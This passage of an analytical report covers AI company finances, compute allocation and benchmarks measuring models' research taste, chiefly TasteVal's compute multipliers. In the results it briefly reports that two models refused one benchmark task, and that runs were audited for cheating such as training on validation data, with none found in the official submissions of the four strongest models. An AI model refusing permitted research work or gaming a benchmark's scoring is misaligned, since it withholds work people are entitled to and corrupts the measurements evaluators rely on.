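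Comparing the two companies' revenue also needs care because they count sales through partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected an earlier figure of about $70 billion, which had counted those sales in full, as Anthropic does. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's revenue was roughly level with Anthropic's in September. The combined total of $105 billion probably mixes the two methods.

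Some of the value of better models never reaches the companies that make them. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters because of contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions. Customers benefit from that competition, but it leaves the company less money to buy chips.

### Investors pay for models that do not exist yet

AI companies get their money mainly from investors rather than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues say that the companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect, although revenue now covers most of Anthropic's operating costs. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion of it.

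The offering on 19 November then raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At the end of the first day of trading, investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its third-quarter rate, the proceeds would cover a little less than a year of it. With its earlier capital and its revenue, Anthropic can pay for considerably more. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from the company's expansion that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier compute.

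Forlini describes OpenAI as struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after it reduced both the amount and the valuation it sought. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, but it reportedly has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, so a few bad months of sales need not force it to cut research.

These reserves make it hard to tell what causes investment. A company may spend money this year that investors gave it two years ago because they hoped for a future model. It may also buy chips because a rival did and it fears falling behind. Expectations about self-improvement attract money before anyone has shown that the feedback is strong enough. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals.

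Investment and capability can rise together for years even if neither the latest model nor its revenue caused the latest investment. Releases that surprised investors would provide better evidence. If a company's valuation and chip orders rose after an unexpectedly good model and fell after a disappointing one, while its rivals' plans stayed the same, the model would be the likely cause. What happened to OpenAI in the autumn may be an example, but investors also had to consider its heavy losses.

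### Waiting for chips

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of the spending is for its own data centres, which will come into use over the coming years.

Anthropic can shorten its wait for chips by renting compute on short-term deals, but it says these cost significantly more than its long-term ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5 billion on such deals in the third quarter. If that figure and Josh You's figure of nearly $10 billion count the same things, short-term deals made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending. They were the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, though a $2 billion charge for matching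 employees' donations also contributed.

It cannot do so for every company at once. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic can keep increasing its spending fourfold a year only if it takes a growing share of those chips or pays more for each. Todd reports that the price of renting compute, which used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026. At a 30 per cent higher price, a company that doubles its budget gets only 54 per cent more compute. When Anthropic outbids someone else for existing chips, it speeds up its own research and slows theirs.

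Cunningham and colleagues assume that a single company's chip purchases do not substantially change the price of chips. That was reasonable when the companies were small, but it looks doubtful now.

Supply can sometimes respond quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, within one quarter. The same purchases also increase capacity for running AI agents by more than they increase raw computing power. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This helps companies run more AI researchers, but probably helps less with experiments that involve training models.

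### How much of the compute reaches research

Once the chips arrive, companies have to divide them between research and serving customers. The estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 excludes the compute used to serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. Experiments therefore seem to take most of the compute used for development, but the figures don't show what share of total compute goes to experiments.

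An invented company illustrates why this matters. It buys 60 per cent more compute because use of its models has doubled:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 80 |
| Experiments | 54 | 72 |
| Final training | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |

Revenue may have doubled, but compute for experiments rises by only a third. Compute for experiments can also rise when sales stall. If the chips have already arrived, the company can move spare capacity from customers to research, so a disappointing product could briefly speed up work on the next one.

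Real figures on how companies divide compute between research and customers are scarce. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the company's first snapshot, covering one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of its AI R&D compute and safety work about 6 per cent. Both are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much compute went to research rather than customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a hypothetical disclosure in which a company spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities research.

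Running AI agents is now a second large use of chips in research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices customers pay. Monthly doubling would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, so it can't last long. Customer prices also probably overstate what the use costs OpenAI. But an agent that writes code for an experiment may compete with the experiment for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on running models for research.

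### What the extra compute buys

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for software progress, with a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Under this formula, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37 per cent.

The formula also implies that better models can increase investment in a way that does not involve customers. If AI doubles the effective labour of a company's researchers, an extra chip for experiments becomes 46 per cent more valuable to them. Tadepalli argues that the company then has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion. In that case better models do cause more investment, but anyone making a simple comparison would attribute to AI assistance progress that also required the extra chips.

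Adding compute to final training has a more direct effect, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, fourfold growth would add 9 points a year, or almost two thirds of the recent yearly gain of 14. This estimate is rough, because tripling algorithmic efficiency each year should add another 7 points, for a total of 16 rather than 14, and because there is little data on training compute after 2024. But if growth in training compute slowed from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which worldwide chip supply grows, it would add 6 points a year instead of 9, and faster algorithmic progress would have to make up the difference.

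### Signs that the link is weakening

One company's revenue is a poor test of the premise, because customers can move to a rival. Stronger evidence against it would be flat combined revenue at the leading companies through several releases that raised the best ECI score. This hasn't happened yet. Investors could also lose confidence before revenue flattens, and companies would then cancel or resell compute they had promised to buy. OpenAI's difficult funding round is some evidence of falling confidence, but in early December Anthropic's shares were trading 45 per cent above their offer price.

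Chip rental prices help to show whether a lack of money or a lack of chips is limiting compute. If prices rise while chip deliveries level off, money is still available but manufacturers cannot keep up with demand. If prices fall much faster than the earlier rate of 30 per cent a year while companies order fewer chips, demand is weakening.

A failure inside the companies would be harder to see. Compute spending could keep growing while customers and research agents used nearly all the new chips, leaving no more for experiments than before. To detect this, outsiders would need regular figures from every leading company on its total compute and how much went to customers, experiments, final training and running research agents.

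## Measuring research taste by running the experiments a model chooses

What a company learns from its research chips depends on which experiments it runs. A model's skill at choosing experiments, or research taste, is hard to measure by having it do a whole project alone, because a poor result could come from a bad idea or a bug in the code. Anthropic's benchmark TASTE leaves out code and checks whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. But those researchers sometimes prefer a proposal that would have failed.

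In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let models choose experiments, had a separate agent run them, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach a given result. Each task specifies the problem, so the benchmark measures experimental taste but not problem selection.

### One agent decides and another writes the code

The Researcher is the model under test. It reads the task, looks at the data, describes an experiment in words and interprets the result. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers. Since every Researcher gets the same Coder, a model gains nothing from being a good programmer.

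Two monitoring models keep the Researcher's and Coder's roles separate. One checks each description before the Coder gets it. It would reject a request to "try better filtering", because the Coder would have to decide what to filter, and a request that contained finished code. The other monitor sends back any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can watch the training curves, ask a go-between model about the Coder's progress, and cancel the experiment if it looks hopeless.

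Each run gets 40 hours of use on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. Thinking between experiments doesn't count toward the 40 hours, but a model can run only one experiment at a time. After each submission, the Researcher learns its score on a validation set. The final result comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees, so tuning a submission to quirks of the validation data doesn't help.

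The benchmark has eight new tasks, including selecting training data, training language models from scratch, adapting existing models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted tasks with no solution online and with a best possible score far above what an expert would reach, so that the benchmark would still work for much better models. They keep the tasks private to stop future models from training on them, so outsiders can't judge how closely the tasks resemble a company's research.

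Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to the task and was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task. The expert baseline is the best attempt on each task, whereas a model's result is its average over six runs per task. With 24 experts and eight tasks, a model that equals the baseline does as well on average as the best of about three specialists.

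### Choosing text in nine languages

One public task that was not included in the benchmark illustrates the decisions involved. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's error in predicting unseen text, averaged over the nine languages, so lower is better.

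The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. A selection that kept the pool's proportions would contain about 1.2 million tokens of Zulu, or a quarter of one per cent of the training text, even though Zulu counts for a ninth of the score. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, but the model would then go through all the Zulu text between four and five times, and repeated text is less useful than new text.

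The pool is raw web text, full of menus, cookie notices, spam and machine translation, while the test text is clean. Strict filtering would make the training text more like the test text, but the pool has so little Zulu and Basque that filtering could leave too little to train on. The Researcher is allowed to have other models rate the documents and to change some training settings, such as how fast the model learns. It is not allowed to translate documents or have a model write new ones.

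The published example of a first experiment is deliberately simple. The Researcher asks for an equal share of each language with no filtering, taking documents in pool order and repeating those in the small languages until their shares are full. All training settings stay at their defaults, and the Coder must report a separate score for each language. This selection is unlikely to win, but it gives every later experiment a baseline. If a later experiment shows that filtering improves German but worsens Zulu, the Researcher can filter the two differently.

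A Researcher with poor taste might instead spend the 40 hours adjusting the learning rate. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 did something like this in the real tasks. They typically made one valid submission and then tried different settings for it, which improved it little.

### Saving time and getting further

The benchmark's main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours of compute and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

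Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. Suppose scores are scaled so that a naive submission gets 0 and the expert finishes at 1, and the model passes 1 at hour 20 and finishes at 1.5. They would then compare the runs at a score of 1, counting the expert's full 40-hour budget but only the model's first 20 hours, which again gives a multiplier of 2.

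The performance multiplier ignores the time taken and compares final scores. In this example it is 1.5.

For a model weaker than the expert baseline, the compute multiplier is the share of the budget the baseline needs to match the model. The multiplier for o1 is 0.07, because the baseline matched o1's 40-hour result with about 7 per cent of the budget, or less than three hours.

A multiplier of 2 means the work takes half the time on the same chip, which is different from taking the same time on half as many chips. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

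Direct comparison with experts fails for very weak models, because every run that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. It is also less informative for very strong models, because nothing a model achieves after passing the expert's best score changes the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into expert units using models they could compare with both references. The conversion is rough, because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold from task to task.

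### Results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are some of them, in order of compute multiplier, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
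| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 (0.42–1.09) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. Its multiplier of 2.3 corresponds to reaching in about 17 hours the result that took the best expert 40 hours, but its lead in score was only 14 per cent by the end of the budget.

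The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so a different set of eight could have given quite different averages. But an easier or harder set would shift all the models' averages in the same direction, so the trend between models is more trustworthy than any one model's average. Two models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the tasks. When all the models and the experts are scored on the other seven, Opus 5.5 still gets 2.25.

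Models can also get high scores by cheating, for example by training on the validation data, which every task forbids. An auditing model reviewed the runs and found no cheating in the official submissions of the four strongest models. Jaffe and Sherburn checked by hand everything it flagged.

Up to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54). Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, had a multiplier of 0.28, and Opus 5.5 had one of 2.30. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives 22 September 2026 as the launch date of Opus 5.5, so the multiplier doubled three times in a little over nine months, consistent with the 3.0-month figure. Anthropic's Opus models alone, from Opus 4.7 in April to Opus 5.5, give a doubling time of about 2.4 months.

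Final scores show no such acceleration. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months.

### How both trends can hold

Progress on a task usually slows as the score rises, so a small lead in score can represent many hours of work. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, and would reach 1.05 after 80. A model that reaches each score in half the time gets to 1.00 at hour 20 and 1.05 at hour 40. At that point, its compute multiplier is 2 and its performance multiplier is 1.05.

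This explains why the two numbers differ, but not why growth has sped up in only one of them. For that to happen, the extra hours needed for a given improvement must also grow as models get better, and the results suggest that they do. Each doubling of the compute multiplier came with a final score about 40 per cent higher from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but only about 17 per cent higher from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. A weak model can improve its score a lot by avoiding a bad approach, and an expert could match that gain in very little time. Near the expert's level, a gain of the same size may take the expert a day of experiments to match.

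Results from shorter runs give some support to this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off after 5 hours, when scores are presumably still rising steeply, the doubling time for final scores fell from 14.6 to 10.5 months. The recent doubling time for the compute multiplier instead got longer as the budget shrank.

So the compute multiplier could have started growing faster in December 2025 even if models' judgement kept improving at its old pace. A company that wants a particular result still gets it in less than half the time, and the argument about feedback depends on that saving. But the 3-month figure doesn't measure how fast models get better at research in general.

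The way the benchmark counts hours may also steepen the recent trend a little. It counts all 40 hours for the weaker run, even though most runs stop improving well before then. Suppose a model and an expert both make their last improvement at hour 30. If the model finishes just below the expert, its multiplier is 30 / 40 = 0.75, and if it finishes just above, it is 40 / 30 = 1.33. The leading models passed the expert baseline during 2026, so some of their gain could come from this jump. In the example, the jump is smaller than one of the three doublings, and comparing the newest models with Opus 5 instead of the experts probably makes it smaller still.

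### A break chosen from the data

Jaffe and Sherburn dated the change in trend to 11 December 2025 by searching the data, not by predicting it in advance. They tried the release date of each model that had at least three models on either side, and kept the date at which two separate lines fitted the data best. Such a search always finds a best date, even when nothing has changed, so they repeated it on 3,000 simulated series with no break. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a break as strong as the one in the real data.

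The date of the break is much less certain. It fell on 11 December in 48 per cent of the resampled datasets and on nearby releases in most of the others. Without the two newest models, 82 per cent of the resampled datasets still showed a break. The test compares two straight lines with one, so a gradual upward curve could pass it just as well as a sudden change. The slow early trend is based on only six models released over two and a half years, so its interval extends to 54 months.

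Since GPT-5.2, experimental taste, as measured here, has been improving faster relative to general capability as well as over time, which makes faster AI progress in general a less likely cause of the break. Before GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, a rate that Jaffe and Sherburn use in two existing forecasting models. The flattening of scores near the expert's level could explain this change too.

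### Where experts still judge better

Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. If repeated runs typically differ by 0.02, an improvement of 0.01 in a single run may be luck. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured this variation and then ignored any gain from a single run that fell within it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with new starting values.

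Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, and usually cancelled only when something was broken. The experts usually changed one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five, while Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than two. Bundling runs together makes it harder to stop when the first result looks bad. Misjudging noise may not matter much in a 40-hour task, where the next score arrives soon. It would do more harm at a company if a team built on a false finding for months.

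Recent models keep finding improvements for longer than earlier ones. Only 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved after hour 30, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's.

### Good combinations and no inventions

Models could also do well on the benchmark without having any new ideas. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

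- Tuned submissions follow an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed submissions combine published methods that nobody had put together in that way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one published method.
- Invented submissions contain at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was invented. A search of about 1,600 more experiments from the best tenth of runs, including failed experiments, found no inventions either. Most submissions were tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and composed in runs above that. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

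The experts invented nothing either. Of their official submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. Combining known methods well is apparently the sensible way to work with one chip and 40 hours. The benchmark has therefore tested both experts and models on research in which invention hardly matters, so the finding doesn't show that experts have an ability that models lack. The 3-month trend may not continue if further progress in AI comes to depend on new ideas.

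### What extra thinking buys

The argument over compute bottlenecks partly depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. TasteVal offers some direct evidence, because a model can think longer without getting more time on the chip. Opus 5's compute multiplier is 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, so with more thinking it got about twice as much out of the same chip time.

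Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version in which Opus 5 had to produce 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output before it could sit idle during an experiment. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions, and set out in advance what would make it stop an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5 at the maximum setting and cost 53 per cent more. The interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance.

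These results give some support to the view that AI researchers could make progress on a fixed stock of chips. They also complicate the trend a little, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly every reasoning model at its highest setting but used a lower one for GPT-5.2, the model at which the trend breaks. If GPT-5.2 would have done better with more thinking, the rise since then is somewhat less steep than it looks.

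A model can save compute by predicting an experiment's result well enough that running it becomes unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 finished experiments from its description and the earlier experiments and scores in the same run. They measured each error relative to the typical change from one score to the next in that run. Always guessing the previous score gives an error of 0.61, and a perfect predictor would still have an error of at least 0.21 because of random variation. The best models' error is about halfway between the two.

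The models' error in predicting scores has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold in nine months. Most of the recent gain therefore probably came from something other than more accurate predictions. A Researcher can choose experiments well without predicting their scores exactly, for example by running one that would distinguish between two explanations whatever the result.

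### Taking away the score

In every standard task, the Researcher can see a reliable score after each submission. Company researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress and can easily choose a bad one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but saw neither the scoring method nor any validation data.

Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both drops are large, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts did only the standard version and would presumably also have done worse without a score, so 0.54 is a lower bound on Opus 5's multiplier relative to experts working under the same conditions.

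Both models sensibly built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5 often looked for public data resembling what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the hidden test score poorly. Opus 5, the newer model, was better at building test sets, but both models lost a similar proportion of their multiplier. This comparison provides no evidence that the trend would be slower on messier tasks, but with only two models it could not have shown much.

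### Whether the set-up was fair

Describing experiments to a separate Coder might handicap a model that is used to writing its own code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do everything itself. It got 0.80, practically the same as its 0.84 as a Researcher. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, scored its work half as often, and cost about half as much.

The experts may have had more trouble with the arrangement than Opus 5.5 did. The monitor rejected more than five of their descriptions per run, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of those rejections were for vagueness. Rejections became much rarer as the experts gained practice. The rejections used no chip time, so they can't have affected the multiplier directly, but experts still learning to brief the Coder probably weren't designing experiments as well as they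 could. But taking the best attempt on each task makes the experts look better, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

The models were much cheaper than the experts. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do considerably better with the experts' budget. That is plausible if the money pays for more thinking, but more runs would also require more chips, so a company short of chips would gain much less from them.

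The thirtyfold saving also depends on the experiments being small. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 40 hours on one chip cost $100, so the expert's time makes up nearly all of the total cost. The same 40 hours on a thousand chips would cost $100,000, and replacing the expert would save less than a tenth of the total. At that scale, choosing the right experiment matters far more than whether the model or the expert costs less.

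### From one chip to a company's research

The benchmark doesn't test whether research taste on one chip carries over to thousands. Frontier researchers run many experiments in parallel and must judge whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Jaffe and Sherburn think a multiplier for parallel experiments would probably grow faster than theirs, which would make the doubling time shorter than 3 months. But they did not measure one, and a model that bundles its runs and ignores noise could also waste compute faster on a large cluster than on a small one.

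Scoring is also quick, usually taking less than ten minutes, and involves little noise, so a bad idea is soon found out. Jaffe and Sherburn rate their own tasks at an average of 7.5 on METR's scale of messiness, about twice the figure for the tasks in METR's first time-horizon study. They acknowledge that the tasks lack some of the features that matter most in frontier research, such as an unclear measure of success and the need to coordinate with others. The multipliers halved in the versions without a score, which gives a rough idea of the effect of an unclear measure of success.

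The largest omission is problem selection, and some evidence from outside AI research suggests that models are weaker at it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Political science is very different from training language models, and the models were compared with published studies rather than with an expert working on the same task. Still, this is what one would expect if experimental taste were improving faster than problem selection.

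*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap may lie somewhere slightly different. It compared models' research proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that people took but fell far behind on the concrete approaches. This does not contradict TasteVal, because what the field went on to do may differ from what would have worked best. But the result makes it risky to assume that the parts of research taste TasteVal leaves out are improving as fast as the part it measures.

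## Measuring research taste by predictions and by experts' preferences

Each attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks takes up to 40 hours on a chip. Other researchers test taste with less compute. Some have a model predict which of two research ideas worked better, after both have been tried. Others compare the model's choices between proposals with those of experienced researchers, or compare the proposals it writes with what a field later published. A model can answer most of these questions in minutes, but a right answer isn't always a sign of good taste, because an accurate prediction may not improve anyone's choice of experiments and experts may prefer the worse proposal.

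### Predicting which idea wins

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first test of this kind for AI research. Each question describes a research goal and two methods for reaching it, and the model predicts which method won on more benchmarks. The answers come from results in conference papers, and the descriptions omit those results. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended, so the model could not have remembered the answer.

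GPT-4.1 got about 52 per cent right. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and let it look up related papers, and its score rose to 77 per cent.

The scoring rule makes untrained models look worse than they are. Wen and colleagues ask every question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and count an answer as right only if the model picks the winner both times. A model that always picks the first idea scores 0 per cent, and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent. A model that sticks to its choice in 70 per cent of pairs and is right in 74 per cent of those scores only 52 per cent, even though its consistent answers are much better than chance. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning to ignore the order.

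Experts found the task just as hard. Wen and colleagues had five researchers judge each of 45 pairs of ideas about language models, spending nine minutes per pair on average. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. A group of the best expert on each topic got 27. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote could easily be luck, and a researcher about to spend a month on an idea would consider it for more than nine minutes. Still, the result suggests that even specialists can learn little from a short description about whether a method will work.

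Authors rarely publish a method that loses to its rivals, so a model might also do well just by recognising which idea in a paper is the authors' own. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. They also searched automatically for other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method. On average, accuracy was 81 per cent when a shortcut favoured the winner and 69 per cent when it favoured the loser, so the system relies only partly on such features.

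Unpublished ideas avoid the problem. Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The sample is small because researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of methods. They trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to 77.1 per cent accuracy. Without such training, GPT-5 got 61.1 per cent and models of the same small size got between 20 and 30 per cent. GPT-5 is far more capable in general and would make a much better researcher, but the small model had been trained on this kind of question. The main test is also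 easier than predicting the future, since the training and test ideas come from the same years.

### From better predictions to better choices

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions help an agent choose experiments on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning tasks. The agent gets 24 hours on one chip for each task and improves a program step by step. At each step, it writes 15 possible next versions but runs only one.

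In the basic version, the agent picks at random. In another version, a language model reads the candidates and the results so far, compares the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament, and runs the winner. A more elaborate version also tries small pilot experiments before choosing, which use up some of the available time. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result of any agent and 1 is the best published result:

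| How the agent chooses among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading them | 0.711 |
| By reading them and running pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all 15, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound that no real agent could reach within the budget. Reading alone achieves about 40 per cent of the possible gain, and pilot experiments raise that to 70 per cent. The same language model wrote the candidates and chose between them, so the improvement came from the choice of candidates rather than from a stronger model.

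Both versions took only about 15 hours to match the score the random chooser reached in 24, a compute multiplier of 1.6. As on TasteVal, a slightly better final score goes with a large saving in time. The ceiling applies only to choosing the next step. An agent with better taste might also write better candidates, which this experiment doesn't measure.

Foster and colleagues had models rank candidates because early trials showed that models were unreliable at predicting exact scores. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the scores themselves, and found that models do this much better when they can read the records of earlier experiments. The records cover 2,653 experiments in nine set-ups, from training small language models to making a trained model run faster.

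Wang and colleagues measured how well the predicted order of a set of changes matched the real order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five set-ups without any records and 0.77 with records from the same set-up. Records from other set-ups also raised the average, from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different group of five.

Old results can mislead anyone who applies them mechanically. One proposed change involved Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's values during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other set-ups, so a simple statistical method predicted that this one would reduce the model's error by 0.018. But this set-up already used Muon, and the change increased the error by 0.036. Opus 5 predicted an increase of 0.035 without seeing any records.

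Better predictions again led to better choices. When Opus 5 could pick three of 16 candidates, giving it records from the same set-up cut the loss from missing the best one by 58 per cent. Wang and colleagues then let an agent choose 24 experiments over several rounds. Its best improvement was 16 per cent larger when it started with records from the same set-up, and 12 per cent larger with records from other set-ups, than when it started with none. These gains are much smaller than 58 per cent, perhaps because an agent that starts with no records soon collects its own.

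The archive took about 172,000 chip-hours to produce, which would cost around $430,000 at the $2.50 per hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid. That is a trivial sum for a frontier company, and such companies have presumably kept records of far more experiments. They could use these records to choose better experiments without waiting for a better model, although nobody has tested whether records from models this small help with very large ones.

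### When the agent also chooses the question

Both of those studies gave the agent a fixed problem and a score to improve, whereas *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let it propose its own experiments. Six models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold in advance and gave the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five by how much they deserved to be pursued. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three models audited the results.

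Running every experiment let Kanke check what would have happened with a budget for only one out of each five. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favorites more often than random picks would have. But there was no evidence that they did better than taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. That is a tougher comparison than random picks, since an agent may well write down its best idea first.

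The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a forecast that gave every experiment the same average probability. But they were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five short plans, so Kanke found no evidence that the agents' own searching and reading helped. With only seven papers, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Passing a threshold is also a poor measure of whether an experiment was worth running. In one case, four agents tested the same idea. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 points and failed. The reviewers, also models, judged that all four results supported the idea.

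The agents did better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. The auditors and novelty checkers judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. Most were fairly safe. 44 per cent also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone, and reviewers thought that only 5 per cent opened a new direction. Models made all these judgements, and two of the three auditors were among the six models being tested. If models share blind spots about what makes research valuable, this design would not reveal them.

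### Agreeing with experienced researchers

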